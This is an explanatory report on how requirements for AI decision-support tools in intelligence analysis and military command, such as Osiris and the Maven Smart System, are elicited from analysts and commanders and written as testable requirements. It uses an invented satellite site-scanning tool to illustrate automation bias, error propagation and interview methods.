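# Requirements for AI tools used by intelligence analysts and commanders

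## What the tools do, who uses them and what a requirement is

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort, translate and summarise what they collect, to find objects in images, and to prepare options for the people who decide. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision which a person then takes. Analysts use them to work out what is happening and what it means, and commanders and their staffs use them to decide how to respond. A tool that suits one group can work badly for the other, since an analyst may have a week to question a finding and a staff officer may have minutes. Anyone who specifies such a tool therefore has to know who does what, and in what order.

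### From collection to a commander's decision

In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service, because a military planner, for example, cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person. Collection provides the senses, with case officers recruiting sources, satellites photographing launch sites, and listening posts intercepting communications. Analysis provides the sense-making and usually involves more than one person.

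A single-source analyst works with one kind of collection, such as satellite images or intercepted calls, and produces a narrow statement, such as that vehicles of a certain type stood at a site on Tuesday morning. An all-source analyst combines that statement with reporting from every other kind of collection, including agents' reports, intercepts and the press, and writes a judgement of what it probably means. In the United States, the resulting product must meet the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which include describing the quality of the sources and explaining how uncertain the judgement is.

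The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) divides an analyst's work into five activities: keeping a list of important questions, staying abreast of new information, analysing it, communicating the result, and building expertise "when time permits". A tool that speeds up drafting helps with communicating the result, but it may hinder building expertise if analysts learned their subject by reading raw reports and now spend less time doing so.

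The finished assessment goes to a policymaker or a military staff. On the staff, intelligence officers keep the picture of the enemy up to date, while operations officers and planners prepare courses of action, which are worked-out options for what the force could do. Legal advisers review the options, and the commander compares them, picks one and is responsible for the result. Recipients also send questions and complaints back to the analysts. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the US think tank SCSP and an Australian think tank, describes analysis as a cycle in which customers' feedback guides what analysts look for next. It also warns that using language models in analysis could affect collectors and policymakers.

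### What AI does at each step in late 2026

Much of the work near the collection stage is sorting. The CIA uses AI to translate, transcribe and triage material (decide what a person should look at first), according to an Aspen Institute paper (2024). The paper's main example is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source material (data that anyone can find or buy). Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts were already using Osiris, which writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot for further questions. It was still in use across the 18 US intelligence agencies in August 2026, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026).

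The CIA has announced more AI tools for all-source analysts than it has shown. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to examine (Government Executive, 2026). *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (Semafor, 2026) adds that he expects such "co-workers" to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that AI had already produced an intelligence report. Semafor reports that no human took part in the writing, while Government Executive reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. In the system that the National Academies imagined in 2019, the analyst chose the hypothesis and then reviewed the machine's draft. The difference between the two news accounts matters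 for requirements because a tool without those two steps needs other safeguards.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has its own chat assistant, ChatDIA. According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, the agency was updating it in August 2026 to work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, said that how agents should interact with one another is a matter of tradecraft that needs further work.

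Staffs have general-purpose assistants for paperwork. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that offers several commercial models, launched in December 2025 and had gained more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The version of ChatGPT that the department added in August is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents.

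The Maven Smart System reaches furthest along the path. Built by Palantir, it is the US military's AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and supporting targeting and command, and it grew out of a 2017 project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a common operating picture, a single shared view of the battlefield. According to the article, it also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munitions. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. One system now spans work that an imagery analyst, an intelligence staff and a planning staff used to divide between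 them. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, Newsmax, 2026).

Maven's use has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps announced a licence in October that opens Maven to all its commands, including reserves, on any applicable network. The previous licence covered only specific units on one secret-level network. A letter of 9 March from the deputy secretary of war ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Eight days before that deadline, Harper still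 described this as an instruction, not a completed change.

Officials usually describe Maven's performance by the pace of strikes. They credit it with helping to strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days. Those figures measure how much the military did with the tool. A requirement also has to spell out what they don't measure, which is how often Maven flagged the wrong thing, how often a person caught the mistake, and what Maven missed.

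### From a wish to a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what a tool must do, how well and under what conditions, written so that a test can show whether the tool meets it. "The tool should be trustworthy" is not a requirement, because two officers could watch the same trial, agree on everything that happened, and still disagree about whether the tool had passed.

Take an invented tool, with invented figures. Every week it scans satellite images of 10,000 sites, of which 100 truly have new military equipment. It gives each site a score and flags the sites that score above a threshold, so that a person can look at them. An imagery analyst opens the flags and passes on those that seem real; an all-source analyst weighs them against other reporting; a few end up in front of a commander. Here is what "trustworthy" might become for this tool:

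- What the tool does: it compares the latest usable image of each site with the one before, and flags any site where vehicles, launchers or radars may have appeared.
- How well it does it: it flags at least an agreed number of the 100 sites with new equipment and raises no more than an agreed number of false flags, on a full week of images that the vendor has never seen.
- What it must let the user see and do: for any flag, the analyst can open both images, read when and by what sensor they were taken, and reject the flag with a reason. The analyst can also list the sites that the tool could not check that week because of cloud.

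The agreed numbers are blank because engineers cannot fill them in alone. They depend on how serious a missed launcher is compared with an hour spent on an empty field, which the users know best. The conditions need as much care as the numbers, because passing a test on clear summer images is very little evidence that a tool will work on winter ones.

Requirements about what the user can see and do are probably the easiest to leave out, since a sales demonstration looks just as good without them. They also tend to be vague. SCSP lists transparency, explainability and accountability as core requirements for AI in analysis, but by the definition above these are still wishes. Part of transparency can be tested if it is written as a requirement for provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what has happened to it since. A tester can pick fifty sentences from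 a machine-written summary and count how many can be traced to the right source.

### Three ways the work can go wrong

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in one step of a process passes into later steps, where it is harder to see. If the hypothetical tool mistakes farm machinery for a launcher and the imagery analyst doesn't catch the error, the all-source analyst receives a report of a launcher, and the commander's map shows an enemy unit. The original error can also come from a source other than AI. In a preliminary assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the US military pointed to maps that still did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use.

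Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of any output, instead of checking for oneself. The absence of a flag is easy to forget, but an analyst who never opens an unflagged site has no chance to notice a miss, whereas one who accepts a false flag has at least looked at something. In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Buyers should want calibrated reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. General distrust is no remedy, because an analyst who rejects good flags loses the benefit of the tool.

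The last risk is that people lose track of the situation. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out these three levels in a 1995 paper. A commander at the first level sees that launchers have appeared at six sites, at the second understands that they cover a river crossing, and at the third expects the enemy to cross within days. A tool can improve perception but weaken understanding and foresight if the staff who used to build the picture by hand now only receive it.

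### Who has a say

Users know the work, and some of them help shape a tool while it is being built. A Pentagon task force builds AI tools alongside the units that will use them. One tool, built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the team leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figure comes from the builder and measures only speed, but it suggests that working closely with users can improve a tool.

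Large systems put more distance between the users, the buyer and the office that sets requirements. The March letter on Maven moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and made the Army responsible for future contracting with Palantir. The office responsible for Maven's requirements is therefore separate from the buyer, and most users belong to neither. Each time a need passes from one group to another, it may be replaced by something easier to write down. Buyers also forget what they learned from earlier purchases. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, urges federal agencies to collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to the next ones.

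Vendors know what their product can do and have an incentive to prefer requirements it already meets. A single tool may involve several layers of vendors. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude model became part of Maven in late 2024, before the Pentagon barred the company and turned to others. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not drop its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A commander who had no part in these decisions could still have ended up with a different model behind the same interface. Test results for the old model do not automatically apply to the new one.

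That dispute also shows why lawyers need to be involved early. They decide which uses the law permits, and whether the contract lets the government inspect, change or keep what it has paid for. Security officials should be involved too, even when a tool is unclassified. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes, November 2026) reported an intrusion into an open-source analysis system that affected the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

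### What the US memorandum and its allied counterparts ask for

Above all these parties stands government policy. In the United States the main document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024. It has four pillars:

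- Adoption: agencies are to find missions where AI helps, remove needless barriers, and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they are to start from commercial or open-source technology, from a range of suppliers, and fit it to its intended use.
- Assurance: they are to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
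- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of privacy and civil liberties.

The assurance pillar rests on four words, which the memorandum defines.

| Term | Definition in the memorandum | What the requirement still has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | What "as required" means, what counts as a failure, and which conditions |
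| Robustness | The ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions | Which level, and how far outside |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives | Whose objectives, and how a tester would tell |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed" | Who monitors, how soon they must notice, and what they can then do |

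Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls this standard precise, though he adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The definitions usefully separate four ideas that people often confuse, but they seem less precise than he suggests. Reliability here means performing "as required", so the definition has no content until somebody writes the requirement. The invented site-scanning tool could count as reliable with almost any rate of misses if its owner had asked for no better. The ban on outside modification is far more concrete and protects the government from its suppliers, but it doesn't help an analyst facing a doubtful flag.

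More detail may come from the follow-up work, which includes standard test methods, a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a revised directive on autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects the four pillars to appear in government contracts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum marks a decisive shift towards speed, while Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose comments appear on the same page as Nguyen's, sees more continuity than change. Neither reading helps much with drafting requirements, because neither supplies the details missing from the right-hand column of the table.

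Allied documents are similarly general. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), of November 2024, turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for the people who build and run AI systems. One principle, "understanding", comes close to what an analyst needs: the people involved should adequately understand a system and its outputs. NATO, whose operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept six principles of responsible use from 2021. One of them, governability, covers the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to do so.

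## Finding out what analysts and commanders need

The requirements for the invented site-scanning tool still have blanks where the agreed numbers belong, and only its users can fill them. Asking them outright rarely works. An imagery analyst who has never counted false flags can only guess how many she would tolerate, and a commander may well ask for everything at once on a single screen. Elicitation, the work of finding out what users need by interview, observation, trial or exercise, takes a less direct route:

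1. Choose people who do different jobs with the tool.
2. Reconstruct a real past case with each of them.
3. Probe the case for what they noticed and what they doubted.
4. Watch them work.
5. Draft requirements.
6. Take the draft back to them for correction.
7. Let them try a prototype, and revise the requirements after seeing what they do with it.

### Choosing the users

*Improving Software Tools for Intelligence Analysts* (2017) lists several ways that analysts' software differs from commercial software, the first being that the people who use it seldom buy it. Developers may therefore hear about needs second-hand, from a contracting office or a manager who last did the job years ago. For the site-scanning tool, they should talk to an imagery analyst who would open the flags, an all-source analyst who would weigh them, and the staff officer who would put them on the commander's map. Someone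 who gave up on the previous tool is also worth interviewing, since those who volunteer for interviews may be the ones who like new software.

Managers should be consulted, but they can't speak for their teams. *The Analyst's Hierarchy of Needs* (Girona, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes two group sessions with analysts at the 2023 Summer Conference on Applied Data Science, an eight-week event run by a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The conference was working towards a "tailored daily report", an automatic briefing for ordinary analysts roughly like the US president's daily intelligence briefing. One participant, speaking as a mission manager, wanted "less find new things, more summarize existing body of things". Discovery analysts work with information in near real time, so a tool built to the manager's wishes would not have met their needs.

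Developers also have to decide how varied the group of interviewees should be. Interviewing people who do the same job makes it easier to tell a shared need from a personal habit, while interviewing people from different organisations shows how much the work varies. The common rule of thumb that about six interviews can reveal the main themes depends on the interviewees being similar. Six interviews spread across four roles would include only one or two people from each role.

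### Reconstructing a real case

Experts asked to explain their jobs in general terms often describe the official procedure. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out how experts actually notice, judge and decide. One of the best known is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989. The interviewer asks about one real, preferably difficult case and goes through it with the expert several times, looking for something different each time.

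| Pass through the case | Sample questions for an imagery analyst |
|---|---|
| Choose the case | When did you last hesitate over whether to pass something on? |
| Build a timeline | What had you already looked at when you opened that image? Who had called you? |
| Probe for cues | What did you see first? What was missing that you expected to be there? |
| Probe for doubts | What did you still not know when you sent the report? What would have changed your mind? |
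| Change the facts | Suppose the image had been four days older. Would you have sent it? Where would a newcomer have gone wrong? |

Interviewees may need help remembering an event. The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *The Cognitive Interview* recommends starting with the setting, such as the time of day and the workspace, before asking about the event itself.

Klein's work with firefighters shows why it is useful to question experts about specific cases. A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house shortly before the floor collapsed, and he attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Questions about the case revealed that the room had been too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire he thought he was fighting. The real fire was in the basement. A designer could not use a sixth sense as a requirement, but could build a tool to measure and display heat and noise.

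In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong used the method with British defence intelligence analysts. They interviewed seven analysts by video and dropped one whose role was too different from the others'. The remaining six were of similar seniority but worked on subjects as different as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each described a typical day and then one memorable task from start to finish. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst then checked.

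All six analysts described a similar process. It starts with a trigger, such as a customer's question or an odd detail in the day's reports. The analyst works out what the customer really needs, forms an initial idea of what may be happening, follows lines of inquiry, has colleagues challenge the result and then writes it up. One compared the early part of the job to being a family doctor, who sends most patients home and investigates the few who seem different. The same analyst kept a record of the sources in case somebody asked three years later, "why did you say that?"

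Hepenstal and colleagues turned each stage into advice for designers. A tool that alerts analysts to unusual patterns should also show what is typical, so they learn why the pattern is unusual. One that predicts unrest should show which missing information would improve the prediction. Another version of the paper, by Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, gives another reason to worry about analysts reading fewer raw reports, and this warning seems more valuable than any of the advice. Analysts use their sense of what is normal at every later stage, so software that extracted the names and places for them could leave them less able to spot anything odd.

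The same could happen with the site-scanning tool. About 9,900 of the 10,000 sites have nothing new in a given week, and an analyst who opens only flagged sites will see few of them. She is unlikely to list regular viewing of these images among the features she wants. The need becomes clear only when somebody asks how she learned to recognise a launcher.

The study's interviews lasted only about 30 to 45 minutes, whereas the critical decision method often takes up to two hours. The analysts checked the diagrams, so these probably match what the analysts remembered, but nobody compared those memories with the work itself.

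### Asking when people trusted a tool and when they stopped

Interviews about past cases can focus on one narrow question. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals about times when they gained or lost trust in an AI system. They used the critical incident technique, a method from 1954 that is related to Klein's, and each participant described one incident. The most common factors were how well the system performed and how well people could understand its output. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so a requirement for better explanations alone would probably have prevented few of the losses of trust.

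Dorton and Harper found that trust also depended on the developers, the people who received the output, and whether users were involved in development. Dorton later reexamined the same incidents to study the influence of people other than the user. Interviewers who ask only about the analyst and the screen will miss this influence, so they have good reason to ask who recommended the tool and what the boss said when it was wrong.

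MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has turned findings like these into questions that developers can ask users. MITRE (2024) illustrates them with users' own remarks. One user complained that a new system took "a liberal interpretation of Boolean Logic", meaning that it did not handle search terms such as AND and OR as the user expected. Another tried to rebuild trust in an AI tool after an incident by checking its reports, but found that this took hours a day and used the tool less. This user needed a quick way to check the reports, though developers could easily have recorded the problem as a complaint about accuracy.

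Trust is still a poor target for a requirement. MITRE points out that people will reject or work around a tool they distrust, however well it performs, and that too much trust also harms the work. An incident shows what raised or lowered someone's trust, but not whether the tool deserved it. The interviewer should therefore ask what the user did next (opened the source, phoned a colleague, stopped using the tool) and whether that turned out to be right, because a tester can observe and count those actions.

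The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* in 2022. In it, Knack, Carter and Babuta concluded that the explanation an analyst needs depends on the setting, including the stakes of the decision. An analyst sorting hundreds of items can use a short cue on each, but one about to base a judgement on a single item needs more detail. "The tool shall explain its output" therefore covers at least two requirements, and an interviewer has to ask about each situation separately.

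### Watching the work

Analysts spend part of the day on work they don't think of as analysis, according to *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (2023). At the 2022 conference, a year before the group sessions, Block, Bookner and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience as analysts. They asked the interviewees what sets off a task, how they find out what other analysts are doing, and how they would change the same information for three different recipients. They also asked each person to draw the flow of information on a blank sheet, with the analyst in the middle.

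The drawing exercise came out of six practice interviews, held mostly with people who had worked alongside analysts. Three interviewees played an analyst and made up their answers, which taught the interviewers the vocabulary without taking up real analysts' time.

Many participants insisted that they worked alone, each with their own method. People at the conference liked to say, "If you speak to one analyst, you have spoken to one analyst". But in interviews, participants described frequent phone calls and chats over cubicle walls. Finished reports "die" in a database because the people who need them never hear that they exist, so somebody often has to call to make sure they do. Urgent "hair on fire" visits from colleagues can rearrange a whole day. A daily report that drew only on the database would miss much of this communication, and one that replaced the phone calls could make things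 worse.

Block and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some come from a single interview. They worked from notes rather than recordings and had finished only one round of analysis. Still, the contrast between "I work alone" and the many phone calls is a strong argument for observing people at work as well as interviewing them. An observer should record every spreadsheet, printout and call that fills a gap between two systems, since each may point to a need that nobody has mentioned. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) similarly argues that the usual approach to adopting AI across defence pays too little attention to the places where people use it.

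Observation also helps with memory. Analysts forget much of how they reached a finding, and replaying their logged steps can bring some of it back. *Requirements Elicitation for Memory Preserving User Interfaces* (Anderson, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) found through interviews about memory that analysts needed personal memory aids and records detailed enough to restore the context of a decision. The analysts were open to an AI teammate if they could see the relevant information and understand the AI's reasoning. Anderson and colleagues also say that writing things down should take an appropriate amount of effort. If they are right, analysts might remember little of what a tool documents for them automatically, even if the record is complete.

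### From a remark to a testable requirement

Duncan, Miller and Borghetti (2023), in *Analysis and Requirement Generation for Defense Intelligence Search*, show one way to turn remarks from interviews and observation into requirements. They studied people who search for documents for intelligence tasks, and worked from the searcher's goals to the judgements those goals require, the information each judgement needs, and how the screen should show it. If the developers later want to drop a feature, they can trace it back to see which judgement would suffer.

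With this method, Duncan and colleagues found that experts need to combine the results of many queries for a single task, a need that a request for faster search would have hidden. Existing tools show results one query at a time, so experts combine them by hand. Their criteria for relevance also change as they learn more. The researchers therefore recommended gathering the results of all queries in one place and showing the current relevance criteria, so that the searcher and the AI can both work from them.

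The evidence came from two experts with 40 years' experience between them, plus the lead author's own seven years in intelligence. The experts reviewed drafts until they agreed that the model was accurate. They had also supplied much of its content, so their approval is weak evidence that another searcher would recognise it.

The invented site-scanning tool can illustrate the whole process on a small scale. Suppose an imagery analyst has used an early version and says, "I don't trust the quiet ones." The interviewer asks when a quiet site last worried her. She remembers a rail yard that the tool had not flagged. A colleague rang to say an agent had reported launchers there, so she opened the latest image and found only cloud. The tool had been unable to check the yard but had displayed it exactly like a site it had checked and found unchanged.

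The developers' first draft reads: "The tool shall display a confidence score for every unflagged site." When they take it back to her, she says that another number wouldn't help, because she only wants to know whether the tool looked. They try again:

- Requirement: for each of the 10,000 sites, the tool shall show whether it flagged the site, checked it without flagging it, or could not check it that week. For a site that it could not check, it shall give the reason and the date of the last usable image.
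- Test: two imagery analysts choose 200 images that are too cloudy to read and 200 clear ones, none of which the vendor has seen. The tool must mark at least 198 of the cloudy ones as unchecked, and no more than 20 of the clear ones.

The second limit is needed because a tool could meet the first by marking every site as unchecked. It is looser because a clear site marked as unchecked only takes the analyst a quick look, while a cloudy site marked as checked could hide a launcher. At the start, she could not have given a figure for either limit, but she could say which mistake was worse and roughly how many unnecessary looks she had time for each week.

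Then she tries a prototype. She opens the list of unchecked sites on the first morning but ignores it after that, because the tool sorts it by site number and the places she cares about are scattered across many pages. The requirement was correct but incomplete, so the developers add that she must be able to sort the list by importance.

### Trying ideas out in a group

Group sessions can produce and sort ideas faster than individual interviews. Girona and colleagues ran two sessions of about 75 minutes each, with ten people in the first and four in the second. Participants wrote what they wanted from the daily report on green notes and what they didn't want on yellow ones, sorted the notes into groups, and then marked what was essential, optional or unacceptable. However, both groups were quiet at first and took up to 25 minutes to warm up. Some people also dominated the discussion for a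 while, which is a reason to have everyone write down their ideas before the discussion starts.

From the notes and the discussion, Girona and colleagues built a pyramid of five needs:

1. The tool works, is fast and complies with the law.
2. Its output is reliable, and the analyst can verify it.
3. It takes account of the context and of what is relevant.
4. It adapts to a person, role or team.
5. The user can rearrange it.

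One participant summed up the bottom level with "If it's slow I'm turning it off". The order is useful because demonstrations tend to focus on the top of the pyramid. However, it is based on 14 people and a first round of analysis, so it is better used to prompt questions than as a ranking.

The votes were also less reliable than they looked. Participants rated "control" as the least essential group of notes, yet they also expressed a wish for control in several groups that they rated higher, including the ones on display and collaboration. Some wording was ambiguous too. "Compliance" could refer to privacy law, to rules on access for disabled users, or to how the tool performed. A developer who only counted notes would have dropped control and written one requirement for compliance when several were needed.

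Prototypes can mislead in a similar way. Design students at the university built mock-ups of the daily report, including one, called the Hive, for a fictional language analyst. Intelligence analysts who commented on the mock-ups generally liked the Hive and thought it better than their current tools. But when Girona and colleagues compared the Hive with the pyramid, they found that its AI-written summaries gave neither sources nor any measure of confidence. Analysts' approval of a mock-up is therefore weak evidence that it meets their needs. The developers should plant a false statement in a summary and see whether the analyst has any way to catch it.

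### What commanders need in order to decide

Commanders have less time for interviews, but their staffs have already written down some of what they need to know. During planning, a staff draws up the commander's critical information requirements, a short list of what the commander must know to decide in time. In US doctrine, the list covers the enemy and the environment (priority intelligence requirements) and the commander's own forces (friendly force information requirements). The staff ties many of these items to decision points, the times or places at which the commander expects to make a key decision about a course of action. The items are questions about the war rather than requirements for the tool, so someone still has to work out what the tool must do to help answer them.

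The launchers that appeared at six sites cover a river crossing, and the commander needs to know whether the enemy will cross there to decide whether to send the reserve. If the enemy could cross 36 hours after the launchers arrive, and the reserve needs 12 hours to reach the river, the commander has to decide within 24 hours of the launchers' arrival. The site-scanning tool checks each site once a week, so its flag could easily come days too late. An all-source analyst writing a monthly assessment might never notice this delay, but for the commander's decision, the tool needs to scan a few sites more often, or the staff needs another source.

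Goal-directed task analysis gets at the needs that a staff's list leaves out. Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situational awareness came up earlier, developed it to work from a goal to the decisions it requires, and from each decision to the information it needs. The interviewer asks what the commander would ideally want to know, whatever current systems can supply. For the river, the result might begin like this:

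- Goal: keep the enemy from crossing.
- Decision: whether to send the reserve, and when.
- To perceive: where the launchers are, when somebody last saw them, and which nearby sites nobody could check.
- To understand: which crossings the launchers cover, and whether bridging equipment is nearby.
- To foresee: how soon the enemy could cross, and whether the reserve would get there first.

The site-scanning tool only finds equipment, and only the first of the three information needs is about that. The method yields long lists without showing which items matter most under pressure. It can help to ask about a past case in which the commander had to decide with half the information missing, because this shows what information he or she could do without.

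Interviews can also show how decision-makers want information presented. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes et al., 2024) is a Turing Institute study of how to convey uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. It recommends assessments that make sense to a reader without technical training, with details of how the system performs available to those who want them. It also proposes short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings. Washington University in St. Louis' *Enhancing Intelligence Analysis*, which draws on interviews with decision-makers in the US intelligence community, similarly calls for reporting tools that can adapt the mix of text and visuals. Both sets of interviews concern what readers prefer, and a preferred format can still mislead. A better test of a format is to ask readers afterwards how sure the analysts were and why.

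### Learning from exercises

In an exercise, developers can see what happens when a whole staff uses a tool at once. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop its use of Maven. Soldiers worked with the software, developers changed it in response to what they learned, and soldiers tried the new version in later exercises. The corps estimated that about 20 people could now match the output of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

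That comparison is better evidence for repeated exercises than for the tool. The exercises brought users and developers together, and they can reveal problems with networks and handovers between sections long before anyone would mention them in an interview. The figure, like the strike counts from Iran, does not include mistakes.

Observers need to plan what to record during an exercise if they want to derive requirements from it. They should note when somebody switches from the tool to the phone, when two screens show conflicting information, and when an officer approves something without opening the evidence. Directors can also cut the data feed or insert a false report, since otherwise the exercise mostly shows how the tool works when nothing goes wrong.

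### A checklist for what nobody mentioned

Users talk about what has annoyed them, so a tool that has never failed in a certain way may get no requirement against that failure. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) offers ten themes that can serve as a check. Here they are as questions about the site-scanning tool:

| Theme | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Observability | Can the analyst see what the tool has checked and what led to a flag? |
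| Predictability | Can she tell in advance which kinds of site it will get wrong? |
| Directing attention | Does an urgent flag stand out from a routine one? |
| Exploring the solution space | Can she look at other explanations, such as farm machinery? |
| Directability | Can she tell it to watch one area more closely this week? |
| Adaptability | What happens when snow falls or a satellite fails? |
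| Common ground | Do she and the tool mean the same thing by "new equipment"? |
| Calibrated trust | Does she learn how often its flags were right? |
| Information presentation | Can she take in a flag without opening five windows? |
| Design process | Who will ask her again once she has used it for a month? |

The themes are easiest to use after the interviews, when the developers can sort their draft requirements by theme and see which themes have none. Predictability and adaptability are likely to be among these, since both concern situations the users may not have met. A theme without requirements is a reason to go back and ask the users, though they may not need anything there. Writing requirements just to cover every theme would produce some that are not based on any user's needs.

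### How elicitation goes wrong

The studies of analysts are small. Hepenstal and colleagues included six people, Duncan and colleagues two, and *A Study of Information Gathering and Result Processing in Intelligence Analysis* three. A small study can still reveal a need. One analyst who can't tell an unchecked site from an empty one is enough to show that the problem exists, though not how common it is. Developers can count the new needs that each interview adds. If the last two interviews still added several, the developers stopped too early.

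Secrecy partly explains the small numbers, and it also limits what people say. Block and colleagues had to agree with the laboratory on how much detail they could discuss in an unclassified setting. Approval for the interviews came only at the end of the sixth week of an eight-week conference. One way around secrecy is to invent a case. NC State's *Sight Unseen, Students Design UX for Intelligence Analysts* describes a fictitious drone bombing that let students work with real analysts on a realistic problem. But an invented case contains only the difficulties its writers thought to include. If the draft requirements never mention a file format, a classification level or a slow network, they probably omit real working conditions, and a developer with clearance needs to check the draft where the analysts work.

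Experts who can't explain what they do usually say things like "you just know". Another warning sign is an account as orderly as the training manual. Going back to a particular case often helps. It also helps to ask two experts to judge the same ten images and explain where they differ, because a disagreement gives them something specific to discuss.

Users may also ask for a faster version of their present process, understandably, since it is the only one they have tried. Their requirements then name a button or a percentage of time saved, but never a judgement they have to make. The interviewer can ask what each step is for and what would go wrong without it. Sometimes the best answer involves no new software. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a UK government booklet, begins its list of users' questions with "Do we really need AI?" Developers can make the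 opposite mistake and change too much. Girona and colleagues describe how US development teams, under pressure to meet accessibility rules, completely overhauled old tools without consulting the analysts and disrupted their work piece by piece.

Analysts and commanders can want opposite things. An all-source analyst may want every caveat to stay attached to a judgement, in keeping with the tradecraft standards, while a commander with 24 hours to move the reserve wants to know whether the enemy is coming. Phrases like "an appropriate level of detail" tend to hide such conflicts in drafts, because both sides can accept the same words while reading them differently. It is better to write two requirements, name the user who needs each one, and show both users the same mock-up. Some conflicts then turn out to be about layout. For example, the commander's map could mark the unchecked sites near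 the river and leave the image dates one click away. If the users still disagree, somebody with authority over both has to choose, and the record should include who chose and what the other side lost.

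## Writing requirements for analysts' tools

US analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which limits their choice of which caveats to keep. Its standards are a good starting point for a tool's requirements because analysts already train on them and agencies review products against them. The directive goes back to a 2004 law that followed the inquiries into the 11 September attacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, the law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is objective, timely and well reasoned.

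ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets five standards: objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness, use of all available sources, and sound tradecraft, which is spelled out in nine tradecraft standards. These bind analysts and their products, so a developer has to decide which parts of each standard a tool can carry out and which stay with the analyst. Agencies may also fit the standards to a product's purpose and deadline. For example, a ten-line alert about one site doesn't need the same discussion of alternatives as a yearly estimate.

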